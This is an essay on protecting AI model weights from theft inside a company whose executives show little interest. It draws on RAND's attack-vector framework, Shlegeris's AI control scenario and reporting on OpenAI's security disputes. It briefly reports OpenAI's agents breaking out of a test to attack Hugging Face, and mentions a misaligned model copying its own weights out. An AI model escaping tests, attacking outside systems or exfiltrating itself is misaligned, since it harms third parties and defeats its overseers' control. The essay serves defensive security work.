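# Securing AI model weights from inside a company whose leaders are not interested

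## What there is to protect, from whom, and with how little support

Model weight security is the branch of information security that tries to keep other people from copying a trained AI model. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, consists mostly of numbers called weights. These start out more or less random, and training on an enormous body of text adjusts them until the model gives useful answers. The company that trained the model stores the finished weights in a set of files. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, who research how to protect such files, told SecurityWeek, a trade news site, that the weights are everything the model learns in training. Anyone who copies the files and has hardware to run them has a working copy of the model.

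Protecting model weights takes money, staff and authority, all of which executives control. An employee who worries about theft may work for executives who don't oppose better security but aren't interested in it. What that employee can still do depends on where the weights are stored, who wants them, and how much disruption colleagues will tolerate.

### The files and their copies

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), published by RAND, a non-profit research organisation in California, set out the framework on which most later work on the subject builds. It prioritises the weights over code or training data because producing them costs far more than using a stolen copy. It cites Stanford University's AI Index report for 2024, which put training costs at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival who wanted to reproduce either model would also have needed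 the data and the engineering tricks. A thief with the weights needs only the computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), and the architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. The stolen files may themselves reveal the architecture.

The size of model weights helps the defender, because files that large take time to move and leave traces in network traffic. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, fills two terabytes. RAND assumed in 2024 that frontier models, the most capable of their day, had reached the terabyte range and would keep growing. The architecture is harder to protect because an engineer can memorise it.

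The trouble is that a company never has just one copy. RAND's researchers considered five environments in which someone has to protect the weights:

- the training cluster, which also writes regular snapshots to storage so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work
- the research environment, where staff fine-tune and test models that have already finished their main training
- internal deployment, where employees use the model for their own work
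- the servers that answer customers over the internet, each group of which must hold the full weights to produce a reply
- the premises of another organisation that runs the model on its own machines.

Different people look after each of these, usually with different habits. The customer-facing servers have to stay online to answer requests from the internet. The research environment tends to accumulate stray copies, since an experiment often starts by duplicating a model. A thief needs only one copy, and RAND's researchers point out that a forgotten, less secure duplicate can undo an otherwise thorough defence. They also observe that most people who use a model at work never need to read the raw files, so staff could use tools that run the model without letting them copy it.

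The theft of model weights can't be undone. A company can change a stolen password or close the account of a customer who misuses its service, but stolen weights run on the thief's machines, out of reach of the company's filters and logs, and the thief can pass copies on. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Detecting a theft the day after the copy is complete still has some use, because the company at least knows what was taken, but most of the value lies in preventing the copying or interrupting it.

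### Theft is not tampering

RAND's researchers studied only theft, copying and mimicry of weights. They left out tampering, which means changing the training data, the training code or the weights so that a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Their list of attacks does not include poisoned training data, for instance.

Theft and sabotage call for different defences. A thief has to move terabytes out, while a saboteur only has to write something in, perhaps a few lines in a training script or a batch of doctored documents, so a cap on outgoing data can stop the thief but not the saboteur. Unlike theft, tampering can in principle be undone if the company notices it, by going back to a clean snapshot and training again, whatever that costs. Both threats run through the training infrastructure, meaning the clusters, code repositories, credentials and tools with which a company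 trains and tests its models, and one engineer's stolen login may serve either purpose.

A company also has know-how to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework to the techniques behind AI progress and found them much harder to contain than weights, because they sit in documents, chat messages and people's memories and can leak in a short conversation. Weights are about the easiest of a frontier company's secrets to gather in one place and guard, which is some comfort to a small group with little support.

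### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND's team studied how thieves might reach the weights by reading the security literature and interviewing 32 experts (the report's conclusion gives 31). Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. The others were six national security officials, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats. An insider is someone with legitimate access who misuses it, or whose access someone else takes over.

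The team identified 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. A vector made the list if the researchers found a real-world use of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. The experts then judged how likely each of five classes of attacker was to succeed with each vector in a single operation. Scores run from 1 (a chance of up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent), in steps of 20 percentage points. The table gives one vector from each category, with RAND's scores from the weakest class of attacker (OC1) to the strongest (OC5).

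| Category | Vectors | One example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking software that nobody has updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Flaws in that system's code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Extra, less secure copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
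| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Prompts that make a system run code | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planting a portable device | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Outside code that the company builds on | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

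These scores are for attacks on a hypothetical average technology company with only the standard protections, which a frontier developer should exceed. An attack counts as successful if it achieves a real step towards the weights, and a complete theft may need several such steps. Many experts gave ranges or remarks, and most commented on only a minority of the vectors, so the scores are the researchers' judgement of where expert opinion centred. They date from 2024, and RAND flagged social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific vectors as likely to change very quickly.

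Even so, the scores show that most ways to steal a model do not require a state. Thirteen of the 38 vectors score 4 or 5 for OC3, the class that contains criminal groups and insiders. Only nine score 1 for every class below the state-level ones (RAND's text says eight, but its table shows nine), and those include armed break-ins, military takeover and getting an agent hired. Attackers without a state's resources can use an unpatched server, a careless login or an employee with a grievance, and ordinary staff can sometimes do something about those problems.

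### Five attackers, five defences

RAND ranks attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and defences by security level, from SL1 to SL5. Each security level corresponds to the attacker class with the same number. On both scales, each level includes the abilities or defences of the levels below it.

| | The attacker (OC) | The defence (SL) | Typical new requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur: one person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Likely stops amateur attempts | Multifactor login, access logs, least privilege (each account gets only the access its work requires) |
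| 2 | A professional opportunist: one capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Likely stops most opportunistic professional efforts | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; logs of every sensitive interaction |
| 3 | A crime syndicate: ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Likely stops syndicates and insiders | Copy-resistant interfaces, approval by more than one person, two independent security layers |
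| 4 | A leading state-level institution on a routine operation: 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Likely stops most such operations | Limits on output rate built into hardware, four independent layers |
| 5 | The same kind of institution on a top-priority operation: 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Could plausibly claim to stop most such operations | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

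RAND's researchers expect the first four security levels to "likely" hold, but for the fifth, SL5, they say only that this is a plausible claim. In 2024 they thought SL5 unattainable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a purpose-built facility for running finished models at that level with proven technology, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for it.

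OC3 puts ten professional criminals without access in the same class as a single disgruntled researcher with plenty of it, because RAND's team judged that the two take a similar investment to stop. The measures against them overlap only in part, so a company can be well defended against one and open to the other. *Securing AI Model Weights* excludes insiders from the threat that SL2, the level below, addresses, and names them as one of the biggest risks that remain for a company at that level.

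The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3, but they disagreed deeply about the levels above that. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. So the framework is most reliable at the lowest levels, where a small group without backing will do most of its work.

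RAND's researchers treat the attack categories in their framework as largely independent routes to the weights, and in most cases one open route is enough. Extra effort against hacking does not make up for a gap in physical security or for a bribed employee. A few people who close five of the 38 routes make theft more expensive and rule out some thieves, but they do not reach a security level.

### What RAND wanted done within a year

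RAND (2024) also drew up a short list of measures that it considered urgent, and that frontier companies had not yet fully carried out:

- Write a security plan around the theft of weights and everyone who might attempt it.
- Gather all copies onto a small number of monitored systems with controlled access.
- Cut the number of people who may reach the weights.
- Harden the interfaces through which people and programs use a model, so that they make poor routes for copying it.
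- Run an insider threat programme.
- Build defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, so that a single failure does not expose the weights.
- Hire outside experts to attack the company as a realistic thief would.
- Adopt confidential computing, which uses special hardware to shield data even while a processor works on them.

RAND said that most of these were feasible within about a year "given prioritization", though the last would be harder than the rest. It estimated that the measures that would stop the most capable attackers, such as physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world, would take much longer, perhaps five years.

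The condition about priority matters a great deal because the benchmarks assume that someone in charge sets that priority. We can infer little from it about companies where nobody does. Even at SL2, management is supposed to promote a security mindset. SL4 requires a security team with the power to refuse compromises that other departments want, and a company that puts preventing leaks ahead of its other goals. An outside attack team needs a budget. An insider threat programme involves watching colleagues, which no group of engineers can decide to do on its own. RAND wrote for security teams with a mandate, so people without one can't use the list in the same way.

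### Ten people and an indifferent company

Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, described the position of people without a mandate. Buck Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI control: techniques meant to keep a company safe even if its own model is working against it. In the essay, published in January 2025, he sorted AI developers by how much care they might take. At the top is a developer that holds itself to something like a 1 per cent chance of its AI escaping in the first year of deployment. Below it comes a reasonable developer in a great hurry, and then an unreasonable one in the same hurry, bad at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. (A fourth case, a developer fighting a war for survival, stands apart.)

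His scenario is a version of the unreasonable developer. About ten employees take catastrophic risk seriously. The company occasionally talks about AI risk but does little about the catastrophic kind. As at many start-ups, people mostly decide how to do their own work, so these employees have some freedom. But they have very little political capital, and they can continue only as long as it is "easier for the company to let them do their thing than to fire them".

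Whatever the ten people do must therefore use few resources and have low compliance overhead, meaning that it creates little extra work for people outside their team. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them with 3 per cent of the company's computing power. Several commenters found that figure generous, and some doubted that ten people could achieve much at all. He expects the company to roll back any technique that makes someone else's job harder. The ten can build something as complicated as they like if the complications stay inside their own team, but anything that affects other people's work has to be very simple.

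Shlegeris was writing about misaligned AI (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) rather than spies, but the scenario carries over fairly well to weight security. The constraints describe the company, so an engineer who resents an extra login step will resent it whether the stated reason is a rogue model or a foreign intelligence service. Some of the defences are also the same, since a model that tried to copy itself out would have to get its weights across the same network boundary as a human thief. The compute budget matters less, because access rules and alerts use hardly any compute. Security measures mostly have to take few engineering hours and involve no purchase that needs an executive's signature.

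Shlegeris also expects there to be far more worried people outside such a company than inside it, and wants those outside to do research that the ten inside can use. In security, that research could produce tested tools and ready-made configurations, which a small team can install much faster than it could design them.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) includes much the same situation in a set of plans ordered by how much political will exists. Shlegeris developed many of the ideas in his essay with Ryan Greenblatt. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work. Under Plan B the US government secures one to three years, and under Plan C a leading AI company uses its own lead of a few months. Plan D assumes minimal institutional support, with a small team inside the company putting limited computing power towards reducing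 the risk. In the first three plans somebody with authority secures time for safety work. Shlegeris's ten, like the team in Plan D, lack that support and have to fit their work around a company that carries on as before.

Leadership buy-in means an executive decision to back a measure with money, staff or authority. Its absence here means indifference, and neither author describes a company that forbids security work. The distinction matters because employees who install controls secretly or against instructions would start to look like the insiders a security team worries about. The ten work openly within their existing permissions and ask for more when a measure needs it.

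RAND's framework tells them what a measure is worth against a given attacker, and Shlegeris's scenario tells them whether it will survive a month in the company. A sensible choice needs both, which comes down to four questions about any measure:

1. What does it cost? Purchases and computing time count, along with the hours of whoever builds and maintains it. So does the compliance overhead, which is often the larger part.
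2. Who must consent? Sometimes the team can act alone on systems it owns. Sometimes another team's engineers have to agree, or a manager, or the executives whose attention is in short supply.
3. What does it stop? A useful answer names the attack vectors and the class of attacker, because a control that defeats a stolen password may do nothing about the employee to whom the password belongs.
4. How does it fail? An attacker may find a way round it, or colleagues may collect so many exceptions that little of it remains. The company may also switch it off the first time it delays a training run.

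## How a security measure gets adopted without an executive decision

Most changes to a company's computer systems never reach an executive. An engineer who wants to tighten a setting needs the agreement of the people who run that system, and if the change causes them no trouble, they may well agree the same day. A small group without leadership buy-in has to rely on decisions like this, and it can get a fair amount done on individual systems. Measures that take staff away from other work are much harder to get adopted. At OpenAI, where journalists have documented years of employees' warnings, it seems to have taken a serious incident for that to happen.

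### From a proposal to a changed setting

For example, researchers might keep the output of their experiments, including copies of models, in a storage system where the whole research staff can read every new folder. An employee who wants new folders to be private by default to the project that creates them has to find out who owns the system, who is allowed to change the default, who will check the change and who can undo it.

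A system's owner is normally the team that keeps it running and gets the call when it breaks. In a fast-growing company, it can be hard to tell which team that is. OpenAI had this problem in 2026, when it declared an internal "code red" and put more than 250 people to work on weaknesses across more than 100 service areas. According to OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing*, staff at first had to track down the right team themselves. The company then compiled ownership records, and AI agents (programs in which a model carries out multi-step tasks) used them to send each problem to a team, with people handling the unclear cases. That raised the share of assignments that teams accepted to 90.6 per cent. Teams still did not accept nearly one in ten, even though the whole company backed the emergency effort. A small group can draw up a similar list for the few systems that hold weights, using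 records its members are already allowed to read.

The owner of a system usually decides its default settings. If a central team runs storage for the whole company, a research team may be free to make its own folders private, but only the central team can change the default for everyone else. Many engineers in a young company have administrator rights on systems they don't own, and they may mistakenly think this entitles them to change the defaults. Someone who uses those rights to impose a restriction gives the security team a good reason to revoke them.

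The owner's engineers and the security team should then review the change. The engineers know whether it will break something, such as an overnight job that reads another project's folder. The security team can judge whether it closes the gap or leaves the same files readable somewhere else. In OpenAI's code red, AI agents wrote all the patches and tested them against running copies of the service, checking that the weakness was gone and that the service still worked normally. People reviewed the consequential changes. Follow-up checks showed that engineers had accepted some fixes into the code that were not yet running across the company's machines. Whoever proposes a measure should therefore check the live system afterwards.

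An owner who can't undo a change has good reason to refuse it. OpenAI reports that it rolled back 0.53 per cent of its fixes. That figure is self-reported and comes from a period when security took precedence over nearly everything else, and bug fixes seldom change how anyone works. People are more likely to want a new restriction removed, so it helps to agree beforehand who may switch it off, for how long, and who will be told. The engineer on duty at night needs to be able to restore access when a training run fails. The owner can agree that the restriction returns the next morning unless someone gives a reason to drop it.

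Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, recommended a gradual start in *The Defender's Window*, a blog post from the summer of 2026. A security team might begin with an agent that has read-only access to one code repository, or one that reviews alerts that staff have already resolved, while a person makes every decision. As confidence grows, the agent can comment on proposed code changes, then sort live alerts, and finally close some narrowly defined false alarms by itself. Brockman's first piece of advice was to get organisational buy-in, which doesn't help a group that lacks it. But he also told companies to start on their most important systems without waiting for a company-wide rollout. A small group can use that advice, as long as someone with the authority to approve the agent's access has done so.

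### Whose agreement a measure needs

Measures differ a good deal in how far up the company the request has to go.

| Who can decide | Examples | What limits the measure |
|---|---|---|
| The team itself | Updating software on its own servers; deleting its own spare copies of a model | It covers only the team's share of the systems |
| One system's owner, together with the security team | Private folders by default on one storage system; a read-only scan of one repository | The owner can withdraw consent, and other systems stay as they are |
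| Executives, or a department with a company-wide mandate | Hiring outside attackers; a rule that binds every team; moving engineers from products to security | It takes money, staff or authority |

Brockman's post describes an extreme example of a security measure that needs nobody else's consent. He asked a publicly available OpenAI model to assess his personal website, and in about 15 minutes it found 13 issues, many of them probably harmless on their own. The model then spent an hour fixing them, which included moving the site to a different host. Brockman owned every part of the site, so he didn't need anyone's approval and the changes didn't inconvenience anyone else. A research team that runs a few servers is in a similar position with those servers, though most copies of a model will be somewhere else.

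Whose consent a measure needs can also depend on how widely it applies. A team can turn on detailed logs for its own tools without asking anyone, but it needs the owner's agreement to do so on a shared cluster and an executive's agreement to require it everywhere. Starting small also helps because a group that has run a restriction on one system for three months can tell an executive how many people complained and how many hours of work it took. This makes the decision easier, although the executive may still not make it.

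The group should involve the security team in all of this work, even a modest scan, because an unannounced scan looks much like an intruder's, and a private file listing the company's weaknesses is itself worth stealing. If an owner refuses, the group can propose a narrower version, ask the security team to record the risk, or take the disagreement to the owner's manager. If it went ahead anyway, it would lose the trust that every later request depends on.

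Employees who are free to tighten security on their own can also weaken it. In a Reuters report carried by NDTV in November 2026, three people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that employees often modified internal tools for their own work and that nobody consistently tested those changes for security problems. OpenAI said it now reviews its internal tools regularly. When changes go live without review, an employee who finds a secure default inconvenient may remove it.

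### How much can ten people change?

Commenters on *Ten people on the inside* argued at length about how much of this is realistic. Shlegeris had assumed that ten worried employees could find measures that don't interfere with other people's work. A commenter whom others call Rohin, writing from experience at Google, objected that there are "approximately zero useful things" of that kind, because production systems are complicated and the companies that build them work under many constraints. Even asking for information takes up someone's time, and Rohin regards poor information flow as normal in any fast-moving organisation with more than a thousand people. OpenAI's trouble in finding out who owned its systems fits this well. Another commenter agreed, saying that builders usually move on once something barely works, and that anyone who wants to change it must offer a benefit that makes up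 for the risk of breaking it.

Defenders of the essay replied that Google has more complicated production systems than most companies, so experience there may be misleading. They added that the essay was mostly about models a company uses internally, which face fewer outside constraints than a service for customers. But they conceded that some of the ten would need more hustle and political skill than AI safety researchers usually have. Rohin conceded that asynchronous monitoring, which means examining records of what people and models have already done, would make some work harder but probably not by much, especially if the same analysis produced something the company wanted anyway.

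The objection is strongest for copies of the weights on servers that handle customer requests, where a mistaken access rule can interrupt a paid service. In a research environment, the same mistake may delay one experiment, and the owner may be a colleague at the next desk.

New logins, approvals and restrictions interrupt people while they work, so Rohin's objection applies in full and these measures need a willing owner. Reading logs afterwards interrupts hardly anyone, and even Rohin accepts that kind of measure. But it does more against sabotage than against theft, because someone has to catch a theft while the copying is still going on.

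One way to meet the objection is to offer people something in return. A commenter suggested safety measures that also improve the product, such as by catching attempts to make a model break its rules. Some security measures have similar side benefits. An up-to-date list of system owners helps whoever is fixing an outage, and deleting forgotten copies of a model frees storage that a research team would otherwise have to request.

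The other argument was about how much computing power the group would get. One commenter, who had persuaded Shlegeris to raise his estimate to 3 per cent, reasoned that ten people out of perhaps a thousand researchers would get about 1 per cent. They might get more because some of their requests, such as monitoring how staff use models, are easy to justify on several grounds. Rohin also started from 1 per cent but lowered it to perhaps 0.3 per cent, because the group's work would use little computing power and would matter less to the company than other researchers' work. Another critic suggested working out 3 per cent of a company's spending on computing and asking whether a company in a rush would spend that much on a subject it didn't care about. The same critic said that OpenAI had promised 20 per cent to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, and had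 then withdrawn the promise. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of that team, also said in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI decided not to keep the commitment.

The critics are probably right, but for weight security the budget matters only when a group wants AI models to read large volumes of logs or search the company's code for flaws. Even then, the group can start with one repository. Rohin didn't think the figure was decisive either, and thought a team could do useful safety work with 0.3 per cent.

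Other commenters worried more about office politics. A company might keep its teams so separate that the ten can't see what others are doing, or it might decide that people who worry about catastrophic risk cause trouble and stop hiring them.

### Years of warnings at OpenAI

Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that some OpenAI employees were raising security concerns before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The five spoke after OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. According to the report on NDTV, the employees told top leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about the company's technology fairly easily. Some concluded from the response that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned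 in April 2026, wrote on X that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, replied that the company is among the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. OpenAI also said it had restricted access to sensitive work. Its head of security in 2024, Matt Knight, had already told the New York Times that the company began investing in security years before ChatGPT. None of this directly contradicts the employees, since a company can spend heavily on security and still turn down a particular request.

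The best-known warning came from Aschenbrenner. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", according to three of Reuters' sources. He told Patel that he considered OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. A few colleagues and a couple of leaders read the memo, and most called it helpful. He sent it to members of the board after what he described as a major security incident.

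The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a syndicated New York Times article, reports that early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and houses its AI. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government and had taken nothing about customers or partners. Reuters later reported that the stolen details concerned GPT-4, and OpenAI said that the hacker saw only Slack channels open to the whole company. The Times dates the memo after the breach and Aschenbrenner dates it before, but the two accounts are consistent if the Times meant the copy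 that went to the board.

Aschenbrenner says that the board then pressed the leadership about security, that the leadership was very unhappy with him, and that human resources gave him a formal warning. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024, and the stated reason was a leak. He had shared a brainstorming document about safety and security with three outside researchers, which he says was normal practice at the time. He also says the company told him explicitly that the security memo was the reason it was firing him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI's spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated his concerns and that "this did not lead to his separation". The two sides disagree about whether the memo led to his firing, which is what an employee considering a similar memo would most need to know.

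Even by Aschenbrenner's own account, the trouble began when he went over the executives' heads, and he could have been more diplomatic and politically savvy. His memo asked the company's leaders to change its priorities. An engineer who asks for private folders on a storage system is requesting much less, and the system's owner can simply approve it. Aschenbrenner's case therefore shows how risky escalation can be, but it is weak evidence about small requests made directly to a system's owner.

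Sharing material outside the company can also put employees' jobs at risk. *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*, a Russian-language article in The Insider based on Associated Press reporting, describes OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026. OpenAI said an internal review had found breaches of its rules on confidential information. One of the researchers, Tomek Korbak, wrote that OpenAI had cited the way he communicated with METR, an organisation the company had brought in to investigate an incident, and that such communication was part of his job. The researchers said OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above the company's short-term interests. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety or to speaking openly. Employees who want outside help with a security measure would do well to get written permission for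 exactly what they may share.

*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) describes emails in which two employees told top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees say that no new safeguards followed. Employees also told the reporters that Brockman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make many day-to-day security decisions, while the chief executive, Sam Altman, is not closely involved. If that is right, some measures that a system owner could approve elsewhere may need approval from someone much more senior at OpenAI.

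### What changed in August 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month Thibault Sottiaux, the senior executive in charge of product development, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. Two other articles differ on what seems to be the same effort. India TV's *OpenAI partners with Cathedral to find security flaws* gives the figure as a quarter of the "product engineers", and TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* says that the company asked a quarter of its developers to set aside some time. That is a much smaller commitment than a reassignment, so the true scale is uncertain, but all three accounts describe far more labour than ten people could have supplied.

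The timing suggests that the incident accomplished what the warnings had not. Brockman came close to confirming this when he wrote that the incident showed OpenAI had underestimated its models' hacking abilities, and that stricter safety requirements were now making internal security work more urgent. The earlier warnings may still have helped by leaving behind people who knew where the weak points were, but the public accounts don't show whether they did.

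OpenAI says that it closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day of its code red, before it had finished listing its systems or their owners. It had started by collecting existing findings into a shared backlog, so staff had probably known about some of the 53 for a while and lacked the time or authority to deal with them. Executives who suddenly want action tend to choose whatever fixes are ready, so a small group still waiting for support can prepare by keeping a ranked list of problems in the security team's own tracker, with an owner's name and a tested fix beside each.

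It is less clear how long such attention lasts. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI said it was planning its "next internal security sprint", for which researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, would use OpenAI's models to test its defences alongside its own staff. Reuters noted that the announcement came after it had asked OpenAI to comment on the employees' warnings. OpenAI also raised its rewards for outsiders who report critical flaws, more than quadrupling them according to India TV. Outside testers and bigger rewards need an executive to approve the money. When a sprint ends, the engineers who joined it presumably return to their products, and the settings they changed stay in place only if the owners want to keep them.

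News reports are bound to give a gloomy picture, because reporters hear about the email that executives ignored and hardly ever about the engineer who persuaded a colleague to restrict access to a folder. The OpenAI record therefore supports a fairly narrow conclusion, that appeals to leaders with other priorities rarely produce staff or money until something goes wrong. Rohin's stronger claim, that almost every useful change affects other people's work, concerns changes too small for newspapers to cover.

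### Two part-time people at Anthropic

Anthropic's security team also started out very small. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish (2024) recalled that in 2022 he and Ben Mann were its only members, both part-time, with a few others helping. Ladish left that year and now runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. By the time of the talk, the team had grown to a few dozen people under Jason Clinton, who had long experience at Google, and the company planned to double it soon.

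It would be a mistake to read this as a story of two employees who won over an indifferent company. Mann is one of Anthropic's co-founders, so half of the original team had a standing that none of Shlegeris's ten would have. Hiring dozens of specialists also takes a budget that someone senior has to approve. The comparison with OpenAI suggests that a small team can grow quickly where leaders want it to, and says little about what the same two people could have done without that support. (A reply under Shlegeris's essay made a similar exception for Anthropic, on the grounds that many people there would try to put reasonable safety techniques in place anyway.)

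Ladish did not think that support from leaders would be enough either. His informed guess in 2024 was that most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. He expected ordinary commercial motives, mainly the value of the weights as property, to bring companies to SL3 and perhaps some to SL4. Past that point, a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't. So an executive who declines to spend more may be acting as much from competitive pressure as from indifference, and better arguments from employees won't remove that pressure.

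### Rules that come from outside

Other industries have dealt with this problem by taking part of the decision away from the individual company. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) compares seven American schemes that make organisations adopt common security standards, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Government agencies and industry bodies set up these schemes because they believed the market alone would not produce adequate protection. The researchers found that an effective scheme needs leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a means of enforcement. Where any of these is weak, fewer organisations comply and more gaps appear.

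In the study, "leadership" means the authority, resources and expertise behind the scheme itself, not a company's executives, so the findings are not direct evidence about firms whose leaders take little interest. By analogy, though, they describe what a small group lacks. The group may have the expertise, and it can write sensible requirements for one system and check whether people follow them. But it has no authority over other teams and no penalty to impose, so its measures have to be ones that users will tolerate without being forced to.

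Mitch and colleagues also identified two principles that make compliance more likely and take little power to apply. Requirements should be proportionate to the risk and to what an organisation can manage, and the people who must follow them should help shape them. For instance, companies have weak incentives to join industry-run certification schemes, but those that helped write the rules may follow them more sincerely. An engineer who lets a system's owner choose the exceptions to a new default applies the same idea on a small scale.

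The study set out four options for AI developers. Standards that the government enforces by law would give the highest security and the widest compliance, but would burden the industry most. Self-regulation with some voluntary help from government would impose no burden but provide little security. A scheme for companies that want to sell AI to the federal government and a certification scheme run by the industry fall between these two. The legally enforced option would include inspections, independent attempts by the government to break in, and protection for employees who report problems, so an employee whose email about security went unanswered could take the concern to an inspector.

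## Reducing how many people can reach the weights

Removing unused access is probably the easiest change to ask a system's owner to approve. Anyone whose account can read the weights could steal them, or a thief could take over the account. Companies tend to grant access more readily than they revoke it. For example, an engineer who moves to another project might keep permission to read the old project's storage because revoking it is nobody's job. After a few years, hundreds of people may be able to copy a model that only a few dozen ever open.

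RAND's urgent measures include reducing the number of people who can reach the weights, and its benchmarks give the details. At SL2, the security team tracks which people, devices and automated processes can reach what, and frequently removes permissions nobody needs any longer. SL3 ends permanent access and limits how many people may have each kind of access. A small group can help with much of the SL2 work, one storage system at a time.

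### From a list of copies to access that expires

The procedure has five steps:

1. List every copy of the weights.
2. List every account that can read each copy.
3. Compare those accounts with the access logs.
4. Remove the access that nobody has used.
5. Make the remaining access expire.

Weight files are so large that searching a storage system for very big files will find most of the copies. The search has to allow for compressed versions. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief might take only four bits of each weight, since models compressed this way still perform decently. That would shrink a two-terabyte model, stored at two bytes per weight, to half a terabyte. The list of copies should also include training snapshots, backups, fine-tuned versions and copies on a partner's machines. Researchers will keep making new copies, so someone has to repeat the search, perhaps every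 month.

Listing every account that can reach the weights is difficult because many of the people who can read the files won't appear on the folder's permissions page. The page may name three groups and no individuals, and each group may contain other groups. A storage administrator can usually open anything on the system, and an administrator of the permission system can join any group, copy the files and leave again. Engineers who can log in to a machine that has the weights in memory, or change the code that runs on it, can often get at them too. Automated accounts need particular care because several people may know the password to one. Checking whether any copy is open to the whole internet is also worthwhile. RAND cites a 2023 incident in which Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data.

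The group then checks the logs to see who has used their access. Even SL1 calls for a record of which account opened the weights and when, so a company without one has a more basic problem. The last 90 days is a reasonable period to start with, though it will miss some rare uses, such as a yearly test of the backups or the use of an emergency account. Someone who opened a file once out of curiosity can also look like a regular user in the logs. A short message to each person on the list clears up most of these cases.

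People who still need the weights can be given temporary access. A researcher submits a request stating the task and gets permission that expires automatically after a day or a week. A stolen login then gives access to the weights only during that period, unless the thief can make a convincing request. Expiry protects less against dishonest researchers, who can copy the files while they have permission, but each request leaves a record of the date and the stated reason. Training runs last for weeks and need an automated account with continuous access, which no person should be able to log in to directly.

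Expiring access mostly fails because renewals become routine. An approver who sees forty identical requests a week starts approving them unread, and eventually someone writes a script that renews a grant every Monday. The system also has to close open sessions when a grant ends, or someone who logged in on Monday will still have access on Friday.

| Step | Whose consent it needs | Who notices |
|---|---|---|
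| Listing the copies on one storage system | The system's owner | Almost nobody |
| Listing the accounts | The owner, and the team that runs the permission system | Almost nobody |
| Comparing with the logs | Whoever keeps the logs, often the security team | Almost nobody, though the logs do show what colleagues have been doing |
| Removing unused access on that system | The owner | A few people with rare tasks |
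| Making the rest expire | The owner, and in practice the teams that use the files | Everyone who opens the weights |
| Reducing the number of administrators | The managers of those administrators, or an executive | The administrators and whoever relies on them |

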